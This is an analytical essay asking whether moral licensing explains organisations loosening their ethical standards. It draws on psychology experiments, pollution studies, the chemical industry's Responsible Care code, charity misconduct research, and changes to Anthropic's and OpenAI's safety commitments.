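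Regression to the mean is a weaker objection to Ormiston and Wong's result, because they related firms' earlier good works to how much harm the firms did later. A firm that does far more good works than average should later move closer to the average, but that is no reason to expect it to do more harm than other firms.

### Asking managers to imagine the decision

Perkins and colleagues' experiments are their best answer to regression to the mean. Random assignment gives every group the same luck on average, so a difference between groups can't come from some firms having had a good year.

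Participants imagined running a company. In some experiments they read that its social performance had been good, poor or neither. In others they imagined feeling especially moral, or especially lacking in morality, about their past decisions as chief executive. They then chose how much to spend on good works and how much harm to accept for profit, such as by polluting or using a cheap supplier with questionable practices. The table compares people who had a good record or a high moral self-image with the neutral group. The scales differ between experiments, so only the two figures within each cell can be compared with each other.

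| Participants | Good works (neutral → good record) | Harm (neutral → good record) |
|---|---|---|
| 415 people, one company each | 4.9 → 4.9 | 35.8 → 43.5 |
| 81 people, three companies each | 5.8 → 5.4 | 27.9 → 22.6 |
| 88 people with management experience, three companies each, reworded task | 5.8 → 5.7 | 33.0 → 29.9 |
| 217 managers, high moral self-image | 5.0 → 4.7 | 40.7 → 46.8 |
| 689 business students, high moral self-image | 5.6 → 5.9 | 46.6 → 44.8 |

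The experiment with 415 people provides the clearest evidence of licensing. Those who read that their company had done well chose about 0.34 standard deviations more pollution, although they didn't donate less. This fits Ferguson's finding that licensing increases bad acts more than it reduces generosity. But harm rose in only two of the five experiments and fell in three, and no other change in harm in the table was clearly different from zero.

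The 81 people who each ran three companies spent less on good works after a good report. But their instructions described good works as competing with priorities such as product development, so they could have read a good report as a sign that those priorities needed the money more. When the team removed this wording and repeated the study with 88 people, the difference almost disappeared. It returned among people who answered the question about good works before the one about the supplier, but the team had not planned that comparison.

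A bad record had a much steadier effect. In all five experiments, people spent more on good works after a poor report or a blow to their moral self-image than the neutral group did. Another experiment, with 287 people, compared only high and low moral self-image. The high self-image group spent less on good works, but without a neutral group, this could mean that the low self-image group was making amends. The high self-image group was also less willing to use the questionable supplier, which is an example of moral consistency.

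The experiments therefore give more support to the idea that executives try to repair a bad record than to the idea that they exploit a good one. Cutting safety tests at an AI company is closer to the choice about pollution or suppliers than to the choice about donations, and the results conflict on the first kind of choice.

### When the chief executive wins an award

Bouwman and Indriawan (2025), in *Moral Licensing at the Top*, studied US firms from 2005 to 2022 whose chief executives had won prestigious awards from organizations such as Forbes, Fortune and Ernst & Young. They found that the firms' air pollution, measured by the monetary value of the damage it caused, rose by about 14% after an award relative to matched firms, and stayed higher for up to five years.

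The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes between two groups. In a made-up example, the winners' pollution causes $100 million of damage before the awards and $120 million afterwards, while the matched firms' damage goes from $100 million to $105 million. Economic growth or a new law would affect both groups, so the estimate includes only the winners' extra increase, which leaves their damage about 14% higher than the matched firms'.

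Matching also partly protects against regression to the mean. Judges tend to give awards after exceptional years, and winners often do worse afterwards. If the matched firms had equally exceptional years, their performance should decline by a similar amount.

The larger problem is that these awards honor business success, so a chief executive could win one by closing a clean but unprofitable factory. Bouwman and Indriawan acknowledge that the awards recognize professional rather than moral achievements, but argue that a reputation for excellence acts as a form of moral credit. That is much broader than the usual definition of moral licensing, which requires a good act.

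Other explanations do not require the executive to have done something good first. Bouwman and Indriawan cite research by Li and others, who found more financial misconduct after awards and attributed it to a sense of entitlement. Malmendier and Tate thought awards could make executives overconfident. David and others found that shareholders were more likely to side with management once a chief executive had become a star, which would give the executive more freedom to pollute even if their attitude toward pollution had not changed.

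The increase was larger where shares made up more of the executive's pay, so pay appears to matter too. Higher pollution also went with better financial results. These findings fit licensing and simple self-interest equally well. The increase was smaller under female chief executives, which Bouwman and Indriawan expected because earlier studies had found that women see themselves as more moral on average. But sex is only a rough indicator of strong moral standards, and firms that appoint women may differ in other ways.

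An award for environmental leadership would make a better test. If licensing causes the increase in pollution, winning such an award should raise pollution at least as much as winning one for profits. Research by Chu and others, which Bouwman and Indriawan describe, comes closer to this test. It found that Chinese firms that developed green technology often did less for employees or charity, particularly when their inventions had received public recognition. But firms that spend heavily on green technology may just have less money left for anything else.

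### Doing good because harm is likely

Harm can also lead to good works. Suppose a firm pollutes a river in 2010, gives money to local schools in 2011 to repair its image, and pollutes the river again in 2012. A researcher whose data begin in 2011 will see only a donation followed by pollution. This problem, called reverse causation, may be common. *The Conditional Effect of CEO Organizational Identification on the CSR-CSIR Interrelationship* notes that earlier work links good works to later harm and the reverse. Kotchen and Moon (2012), as Bouwman and Indriawan summarize them, found that responsible and irresponsible conduct tend to go together but found no causal link.

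A firm may even do good before it has done any harm, as insurance, because customers and officials may be more forgiving if something goes wrong later. Suppose a reputation for good works costs $2 million a year and would halve the $50 million cost of a serious accident. For a firm with a 10% yearly chance of an accident, the reputation saves $2.5 million a year on average, which is more than it costs. It would save a firm with a 2% chance only $0.5 million, so that firm has no financial reason to build one. The more dangerous firm therefore does more good and later has more accidents, although its good works don't cause them.

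Insurance can also make a firm more careless. Suppose the dangerous firm could spend $1.5 million on repairs that would cut its yearly risk from 10% to 5%. Without the reputation, the repairs save $2.5 million on average and are worth making. With it, an accident costs only $25 million, so the repairs save $1.25 million and a firm that cares only about money will skip them. The good works then lead to more harm because the firm has calculated how other people will react, even if nobody there feels entitled to anything.

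Executives may take less care because they calculate that their company's reputation for good works would soften the consequences of an accident. Company records can rarely distinguish this calculation from the reputation account of licensing, because both depend on outsiders knowing about the good works. The self-image account is easier to distinguish because it predicts carelessness even at firms whose good works are secret and so can't soften the consequences of an accident through reputation.

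King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, pointed out that an industry code can also serve as insurance. After an accident, a member can cite the code as evidence that it was following accepted practice and cared about the risks.

### The chemical industry's code

King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, an American chemical industry code that, like an AI safety framework, lets companies set many of their own targets. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of the public that viewed the industry favorably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched the code and required every member to adopt it.

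The code contained over 100 management practices but set no required level of emissions. A company had to reduce its waste continually, which it could do by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The code did not require outside inspectors to check these reports. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

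King and Lenox examined 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996, using emissions data that companies had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. When the program began in 1990, its members polluted more than comparable firms. They then improved more slowly than non-members, even as the industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half.

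The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. That comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, and their performance didn't change significantly when they did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the code had done harm, but more confident that it had not sped up improvement. They also noted that members might have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

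Companies that choose to join the program may already differ from those that don't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this self-selection in a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant in question. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might persuade the company to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the program. If the Louisiana plant then pollutes more than similar plants outside the program, its existing pollution can't be why the company joined.

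With this correction, plants in the program produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside it. By comparison, pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. But the correction has a weakness. If pressure in New Jersey led the company to move dirty production to Louisiana, pollution there would rise even if the code had no effect.

The estimate also depends on the data and the statistical model. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger analyzed 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect of membership on air pollution per employee in their main models, although some other models showed an increase of 7% to 9%. The gap between members and non-members was at least four times as large before they corrected for self-selection, so most of it seems to have come from dirtier firms joining rather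 than from licensing.

Free-riding could explain the rest. A better reputation for the chemical industry helps every member, and the code had no penalties or inspections, so a company could benefit without paying to follow it. Managers might also have felt that signing the code proved their good intentions and entitled them to relax. Either motive would lead to more pollution.

Some of the evidence fits free-riding better than licensing. If joining made managers feel licensed, firms that joined late should have got worse afterwards. King and Lenox found no significant change in these firms, though there were too few of them to settle the matter. The code also seems to have made accidents less likely over the same period, though estimates of the reduction vary widely with the method. A free-rider still has good reason to prevent accidents, which can destroy the company's own plant and kill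 its own workers, whereas the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on other people. A general feeling of entitlement should have made managers careless about both accidents and emissions.

In the earlier draft, the program's effect on pollution was worse for plants that had been cleaner to begin with. Licensing might predict this, since their managers had more to be proud of. But these plants also had less to learn from other members and were under less pressure to improve.

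The nuclear power industry is a useful comparison. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could report a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the institute also had fewer companies to supervise and less competition among them, so penalties may not have been the only reason for its success.

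Responsible Care later introduced outside checks. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, says in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, recommends impartial checks backed by pressure from governments or campaigners. But audits wouldn't reveal why members had polluted more, because an inspector who can impose penalties would restrain both free-riders and self-satisfied managers.

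An experiment inside member companies could separate licensing from free-riding. Before plant managers set next year's pollution-control budgets, researchers would ask half of them to review everything their plant had done to follow the code, and the other half to review its shipping arrangements. Every manager would have the same opportunity to free-ride, since every plant would belong to the program. If the managers who reviewed their compliance set smaller budgets, licensing would be a plausible explanation, unless the review had shown them that their plants needed less work.

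## Misconduct in charities that see themselves as good

Charities are the closest available comparison for an AI company founded with a safety mission, although they have no stockholders. A charity exists for its mission, and many people work there because they believe in it. The firms that joined Responsible Care existed to sell chemicals and added its code to that business.

Isabel de Bruin Cardoso, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, has led research on whether a charity's belief in its own goodness can lead to misconduct. She explains in *The NGO Halo effect* that the question came out of her work advising the United Nations and various nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), a category that includes charities, on preventing sexual harassment and abuse. These organizations typically had safeguarding rules that an auditor could check, but the rules didn't always prevent abuse or bring it to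 light. She wondered whether people who thought of their organization as good saw little need for such rules.

### What 34 people described

De Bruin Cardoso and three colleagues interviewed 34 NGO staff and volunteers for *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023) and identified 151 cases of unethical behavior, of 17 types. The most common type was favoritism or nepotism in hiring, which came up in 47% of the interviews, according to a summary for practitioners, *How moral goodness drives unethical behaviour in NGOs* (2024). The team linked 139 of the cases (92%) to what they call the NGO halo effect. In their account, glorifying the organization's mission, morals or staff leads people to commit, excuse or overlook misconduct.

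They attributed 22% of the cases, about 33, to moral justification, in which people put the mission ahead of everything else and accept wrongdoing as a means to it. The typical example is giving donors false figures. De Bruin Cardoso gives another example in Rotterdam School of Management (2024), of charities that feature White employees in their campaigns because images of White rescuers bring in more money.

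Another 25%, about 38 cases, involved moral superiority, in which people rank their organization's values above the law or other people's norms. One charity executive told her, "We have no doubt that what we do is right." In an article for general readers, de Bruin Cardoso (2025) illustrates moral superiority with Women on Waves, a group that offers abortion services in countries where abortion is illegal. She doesn't attribute that example to the interviews, and many people wouldn't call it misconduct, since supporters of abortion rights would see it as principled defiance of a bad law. It also isn't obviously self-serving, as an act would have to be to count as moral licensing.

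The largest share, 45% or about 68 cases, went to moral naivety, in which people assume that their colleagues are good and so don't check on them or enforce the rules. Some interviewees called their colleagues "heroes" or "angels". Almost a quarter said they ignored behavior such as discrimination, sexual harassment or bullying and gave the colleague another chance. Here the halo affects the bystander's judgment, and the harasser may have felt no moral license. This is closer to observer-licensing, in which a good reputation makes other people more lenient. At an AI company, an engineer might accept a colleague's test results without checking them because the colleague is known to worry about safety.

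The 92% figure depends heavily on how the team sorted the cases, which they did using broad categories from their own theory. Almost any unpunished offense, in any workplace, could be attributed to too much trust in colleagues. A stricter test would mix the charity cases with cases from banks and shops, remove the names and missions, and ask people who had never heard of the theory to attribute each case to the halo, greed, pressure from above or bad management. If they also blamed misplaced trust for nearly half of the bank cases, the 45% would not be evidence of a problem specific to charities.

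Every case in the study involved misconduct, so there were no honest decisions for comparison. If 90% of a charity's staff glorify its mission, about 90% of the misconduct there would involve people who glorify it, even if doing so had no effect on their behavior. The 151 cases also came from only 34 people, an average of more than four each, so one interviewee's view of an employer could affect several cases. The practitioners' summary lists the small sample as a limitation and states that, as the first empirical study of the halo effect, the research can't show that the halo was the only or main cause of the misconduct.

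### Putting a number on the halo

The next step was a questionnaire that scores how strongly people glorify their organization's mission, morals and staff. May (2024) reports in *‘NGO halo effect’ associated with unethical behaviour in & by charities* that 256 employees of charities around the world, surveyed in 2023, strongly believed that their cause was "sacred" and "extraordinarily important". May also quotes de Bruin Cardoso as saying that they strongly believed it was acceptable to achieve the mission "by any means necessary".

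Her team then used regression, which estimates how one measure rises or falls with others, and found that more glorification of the mission, the morals or the staff went with more unethical behavior. De Bruin Cardoso reports that two such studies covered 804 people in total and that the association was statistically significant. *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices* (2025), a summary of the resulting paper by de Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein, calls the questionnaire the first tool for measuring this link.

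None of these accounts gives the size of the association, and in samples this large even a very weak one can be statistically significant. Among 256 people, a simple correlation of about 0.12 would be significant, and glorification would then account for about 1.5% of the differences in misconduct. Among 804 people, a correlation of 0.07 would be significant and would account for half a percent. The significant results therefore don't show whether the halo matters a great deal or hardly at all.

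The direction of cause and effect is uncertain too. De Bruin Cardoso argues that when people's identity depends on a charity, misconduct there threatens their view of themselves as good, so they play it down. But the same threat could lead people to glorify the charity after they have done something wrong. A fundraiser who has exaggerated results in a report to donors might reassure herself that the cause is sacred. A survey taken at a single point in time would show the same association either way.

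Self-reports could distort the result in either direction. Some people choose strong answers to every question, which would create an association between any two scores. But if the halo makes people overlook misconduct, those with the highest scores should also be the least likely to report it, and the measured association would be weaker than the true one.

### Are charities worse than other employers?

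If seeing itself as good makes an organization behave badly, charities might have more misconduct than businesses. The interviews and the halo surveys covered only people in charities, so they can't be used to compare the two. The Ethics Resource Center's *National Nonprofit Ethics Survey* (2008), an older American survey, allows a rough comparison. Interviewers telephoned 3,452 employees in 2007, including 558 at nonprofits, which in this survey meant charities, religious bodies, educational institutions and associations.

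In the previous year, 55% of the nonprofit employees had seen at least one kind of misconduct at work, compared with 56% in business and 57% in government. These rates are effectively the same, since the nonprofit figure has a margin of error of about four points. Fraud in general, which included lying to outsiders, was also about equally common in all three sectors. However, 8% of nonprofit employees had seen someone alter financial records, compared with 5% in business.

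Nonprofits had done better than the other sectors in the Center's earlier surveys, with a low of 43% in 2003. Part of the rise to 55% may be because the survey asked about 18 kinds of misconduct in 2007, up from nine in 2003, and people are more likely to have seen at least one item on a longer list. The Center says that people also saw a larger share of the kinds it asked about.

A mission could still have an effect even though the rates are equal. Nonprofit employees were more likely than business employees to say that their job never conflicted with their values (45% against 40%). A mission might attract more scrupulous people and then make them too trusting, and the two effects could cancel out. Charity staff might also miss more of the misconduct around them. But the survey doesn't support the idea that organizations with a mission generally behave worse than others. A claim that AI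 companies with a safety mission behave worse than those without one would need separate evidence.

The same survey found a much larger difference among nonprofits. Where there was little or no ethics program, 68% of employees had seen two or more kinds of misconduct in a year, compared with 22% where employees described a well-implemented program. This comparison is probably partly circular, since people who have watched a colleague get away with something are unlikely to say that the program works. Still, it fits what de Bruin Cardoso noticed as a consultant, that having safeguarding rules was not enough. An AI company's safety framework could fail in the same way if managers trusted each other too much to apply it.

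### Past goodness and future benefit

In *Beware of organizational saints*, Ashforth and Lange (2016) offer a broader theory of why people and organizations that see themselves as moral might do harm. They accept that good actors tend to do good things, but they give two examples of how a moral self-image can backfire. One is licensing, and the other is strong moral conviction, which can lead people to pursue a cause by harmful means. In their example, tree-spiking, a tactic attributed to the environmental group Earth First!, was meant to stop the logging of old forests but put loggers in danger.

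Someone who spikes a tree may think that the forest is worth the risk to a logger, without thinking that his past good deeds have earned him the right to endanger anyone. He would then be reasoning that the end justifies the means, which differs from licensing because it relies on a future benefit instead of past goodness. Ashforth and Lange define immoral behavior as self-interested behavior that harms others and that outsiders would generally consider unjustified. Tree-spiking fits this definition only if serving one's cause counts as self-interest.

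Shalvi and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Serving Justifications*, make a similar distinction between licensing and what they call self-serving altruism, in which people excuse a lie because it also benefits someone else. In one experiment they review, participants rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported. They were more willing to lie when a partner shared the winnings. Their excuse was the partner's gain, so they didn't need an earlier good deed.

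At the invented AI lab, a manager might approve the cut from eight weeks of testing to five because the lab has always been careful. That would be licensing. Another manager might approve it because launching first would pay for safety research and stop a reckless rival from setting the pace. Both would vote the same way, but they would part company if the circumstances changed:

| Change at the invented lab | Manager who relies on the lab's record | Manager who relies on the mission |
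|---|---|---|
| The launch would raise profits but do nothing for safety | Still feels free to approve | Has no reason to approve |
| The lab is new and has a mission but no record | Has little to draw on | Has the same reason as before |
| Approving would cost the manager a bonus | Has less to gain from approving | May approve anyway, as a duty |

The new lab is a slightly less clear case than the table suggests, because some experiments indicate that people also take credit for good deeds they only plan to do.

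Most of the charity evidence seems to concern a charity's mission rather than its record of good deeds. False reports to donors bring in money for the cause. *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness* (2024), which sets out the theory behind the interviews, describes moral justification as an "end-justifies-the-means mentality". The theory draws on research into how people take part of their identity from groups and into the discomfort they feel when their beliefs and conduct clash. It doesn't require anyone to have done a good deed first.

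A charity worker who pads her expenses because she has given the cause ten hard years of work would be a clear case of licensing. The padding does nothing for the mission, so she could justify it only by her past work. The closest category in de Bruin Cardoso and colleagues' study is moral superiority, which includes individuals who think they are morally better than others and act accordingly. Some of the 38 or so cases in that category may therefore involve licensing, but it also includes organizations that trust their own values over the law.

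Licensing research gives some reason to expect the opposite of what the halo surveys found. Conway and Peetz found that people acted consistently with their morals when they thought about abstract traits, and the review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about values. An employee who calls the charity "part of their DNA" therefore seems likely to act consistently too. If such employees do misbehave more, devotion to the mission and trust in colleagues are likelier explanations than licensing.

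The two kinds of reasoning can still occur in the same person. Three studies by Gert Cornelissen and others, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Do-gooder or Ne’er-do-well*, found that after recalling a good deed, people who judged actions by their outcomes gave a partner fewer coins and cheated more on a test they scored themselves, while people who judged actions by rules gave more and cheated less. If this is right, the people most open to arguments from the mission are also the most prone to moral licensing. But other large experiments that asked people to recall good deeds have failed to find licensing, so the result needs to be replicated.

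The distinction affects how to prevent the cut in testing. Telling managers that past care doesn't entitle them to be careless now would answer a manager who relies on the lab's record, but it would have no effect on one who thinks the launch will make the world safer, and who may be right. Her argument relies on a prediction, though, and a year after the launch the board could check how much of the revenue went to safety research and whether the rival had slowed down. The mission arguments that real AI companies use also rely on predictions.

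## What AI companies did after earning safety credentials

Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened safety commitments since they became known for caution, and both have also held back products or turned down business. Managers might have loosened the commitments because they felt morally licensed, but they also had several other reasons to do so.

### Four rival explanations

Competitive pressure is the simplest alternative to moral licensing as an explanation for why a company with a safety credential might loosen its standards. A company that tests for eight weeks may lose customers to one that tests for two, whatever its managers think of themselves. If competition is the cause, companies without a safety credential should act the same way under the same pressure. The company with the credential should also become stricter again when it has a comfortable lead, or when the law holds its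 rivals to the same standards. Under moral licensing, there is no reason to expect a company's standards to depend on its rivals' progress.

A company may also have used safety as marketing from the start, in which case it never had the scruples that licensing is supposed to weaken. Such a company would keep the safeguards that customers and regulators notice, neglect the others, and stop talking about safety once doing so no longer helped its business. Publishing many safety papers doesn't rule this out. Of the 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that Delaney and colleagues classified, 31 were about training models on human feedback, which began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more useful.

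Leaders may instead have sincerely changed their minds. If so, they should be able to name the evidence that persuaded them, and bad news should make them stricter as readily as good news makes them looser. A new executive with no safety record should also reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Under moral licensing, the newcomer would be more cautious than colleagues who had such a record.

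If risk compensation is the cause, the extra risk should be limited to the danger the safeguard covers. Better filters for questions about biological weapons might make managers less worried about misuse, but not about thieves copying the model. If the filters turned out not to work, the managers should become cautious again. Moral licensing could continue even then, because the managers would still remember having worked hard on the filters.

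More than one of these explanations can be true of the same decision. To judge between them, we need to know whether the credential came before the decision, whether anyone cited it, and what companies without it did.

### Anthropic rewrites its framework

The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used AI Safety Levels, which are sets of precautions that get stricter as models gain dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models got ahead of its precautions, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, calls the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

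In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic also wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and changed several of these terms.

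| Subject | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions fall behind the models | Pause training or delay release | Delay in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Rivals build dangerous models | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | A reason not to commit to the strictest precautions alone |
| Precautions for future models | Required levels, each defined before the company reaches it | Recommendations for the whole industry, plus public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
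| Public reporting | Share test results where possible | Publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic blamed a collective action problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to study safety. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet.

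Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all competitors with comparable models have strong precautions, it will delay if necessary to match them. But neither promise applies if even one competitor with weak precautions is close behind. Anthropic could then go ahead, although in the 2023 footnote it had refused to accept this kind of race as an excuse.

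Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had become hard to interpret, because its models passed most of the quick biology tests but this was not enough to show that they were dangerous. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly on safety than it had hoped. Third, some of the precautions for future models might be impossible for one company to take alone. The research organization RAND had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

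The trial results and the slow pace of government were new information, so a sincere change of mind can explain part of the revision. But Anthropic had already planned for the danger of a race in 2023, so its stated reasons fit competitive pressure at least as well as a sincere change of mind. OpenAI made a similar change ten months earlier, in April 2025, when it updated its own framework to reserve the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also has a safety credential, so this comparison can't show what a company without one would have done, and a company that had never promised to pause would have had no such promise to withdraw.

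Risk compensation fits less well. Anthropic said it had built better filters against chemical and biological weapons, but it argued that the precautions for more capable models were too hard to achieve alone, not that the filters made the old commitments unnecessary.

The case for moral licensing is that the company already had a safety credential and reviewed it before loosening the policy. Its announcement first lists what the policy had achieved, including stronger safeguards and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and then explains what had not worked. Similarly, participants in licensing experiments recall a good deed before facing a temptation. But any fair review of a policy would list its successes, so putting them first is weak evidence of licensing.

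The loosening was also gradual. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level. That May, when it first activated the third level of precautions, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. We would expect a series of small changes, each with a reasonable explanation, if the company's record worked as a moral credential. But Anthropic also added new danger thresholds in 2024 and 2025, which we would not expect if it were steadily becoming more permissive.

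Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute prefers the marketing explanation, calling the 2026 revision "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". In her view, Anthropic had always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as the use of Claude in fraud. If she is right, the revision removed a promise that had never restrained the company much. But a company protecting its brand could have kept the strict wording and set easy standards for the levels it had not yet defined. Anthropic said it had considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

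Anthropic's later conduct gives some evidence that its safety work continued. One of its nonbinding goals was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic set the goal itself, expected to meet it, and judged its own success. It has issued four more versions of the framework since February, most recently in July 2026.

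The company's later choices are harder to reconcile with its original promise to be able to afford a pause. By late 2026, its purchase and lease commitments would have made a long pause extremely expensive. Managers who signed those contracts may have felt that their safety record justified the risk, or they may have just needed the computers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, confirms that the original commitment covered development as well as release, so a pause would have stopped work on the new models that were supposed to pay for those contracts.

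### OpenAI's mission and its promise of computing power

OpenAI's credential began with its legal form. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that intended to benefit humanity without having to make money for investors. In its 2018 Charter, it said its main duty was to humanity. To address the danger of a race, it also said that if another careful project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

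OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify for this promise, and it has a strong interest in finding that none does. A safety credential might make that conclusion easier to reach, since people who think of their own company as the careful one have a ready reason to doubt its rivals.

In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investment and pay capped returns, up to 100 times the original stake for the first investors. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the board and about a quarter of the stock. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change on conditions that included a safety committee with the power to halt releases.

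OpenAI had its mission well before the restructuring and cited it as a reason for the change, arguing that fulfilling the mission required far more money. Charity workers reason similarly when they justify a doubtful act by its future benefits, and this reasoning doesn't depend on a record of good deeds. Competitive pressure could also explain the restructuring, because companies such as Google and Meta could already raise money without a cap. Those companies were commercial from the start and never faced a comparable choice, so their conduct can't show whether OpenAI's mission made the choice easier.

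The alignment pledge better matches the experiments on planned good deeds. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, meaning methods for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. The words "to date" fixed the amount, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold during that period, the pledge would equal 2% of the new total.

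In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that it had never received the share OpenAI pledged. OpenAI had received credit for the pledge as soon as it was announced, long before anyone could check whether the company had kept it.

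If moral licensing was at work, the public pledge made it easier for managers to refuse the team's requests. Competition could also explain the refusals, because product teams wanted the same scarce chips. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether OpenAI also refused requests from long-term research teams that had never received a public pledge. If managers treated those teams just as badly, the pledge probably made no difference.

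*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* counts 64 uses of "safe" and "safety" in OpenAI's web articles in 2022, 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. Uses of "alignment", the term for the dissolved team's research, fell from 57 in 2022 to 40 in 2024. The counts don't adjust for how much OpenAI published each year, and a company with hundreds of millions of new users would have more to say about safety in any case. So although the pattern looks like marketing that grew as a technical commitment faded, it isn't conclusive.

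### Anthropic's draft law

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Gold (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company, long seen as the leading lab that promoted safety, was now on the defensive.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would examine the models, and AI companies could pay them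 as long as payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress had introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators and license them, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would also need a federal court's approval to block a model, and the court would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override some state laws without letting the department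 set stricter standards later, but Hashim found it better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on the risks of AI systems that automate AI research.

The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's stated position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should regulate AI much as it regulates aircraft, and that it should block or reverse the release of models that failed to meet high safety standards. An aircraft maker must show that a new design is safe before airlines can use it, whereas under the draft the government would have to show that a model was dangerous.

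*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put existing proposals into legal language, left out newer ideas, and took its risk threshold from California law. He also argued that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. But California uses that threshold to decide which risks companies must plan for and report, not to limit when officials can stop a release. The company said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

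Competitive pressure explains this case less well than it explains the new framework. Anthropic had said it couldn't take the strictest precautions alone because careless rivals would overtake it. A strong federal law would largely solve that problem by binding its American rivals too. If fear of those rivals were the main motive, we would expect Anthropic to ask for a stronger law than the one already before Congress.

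Ordinary self-interest remains a good explanation, since a law that makes models easier to block threatens the revenue of every company that sells them. Anthropic also had a particular reason to fear the government, which had banned federal agencies from using its products earlier that year. According to Mowshowitz, officials had already shown with Anthropic's Fable 5 model that they could block a model first and argue about it later. Both he and Hashim thought the company was trying to protect itself. Anthropic may also have sincerely changed its mind about how far to trust officials, even if the change suited it. Political bargaining may have played a part too. Cimino noted that some members of Congress would not support a bill that didn't limit regulation somewhere.

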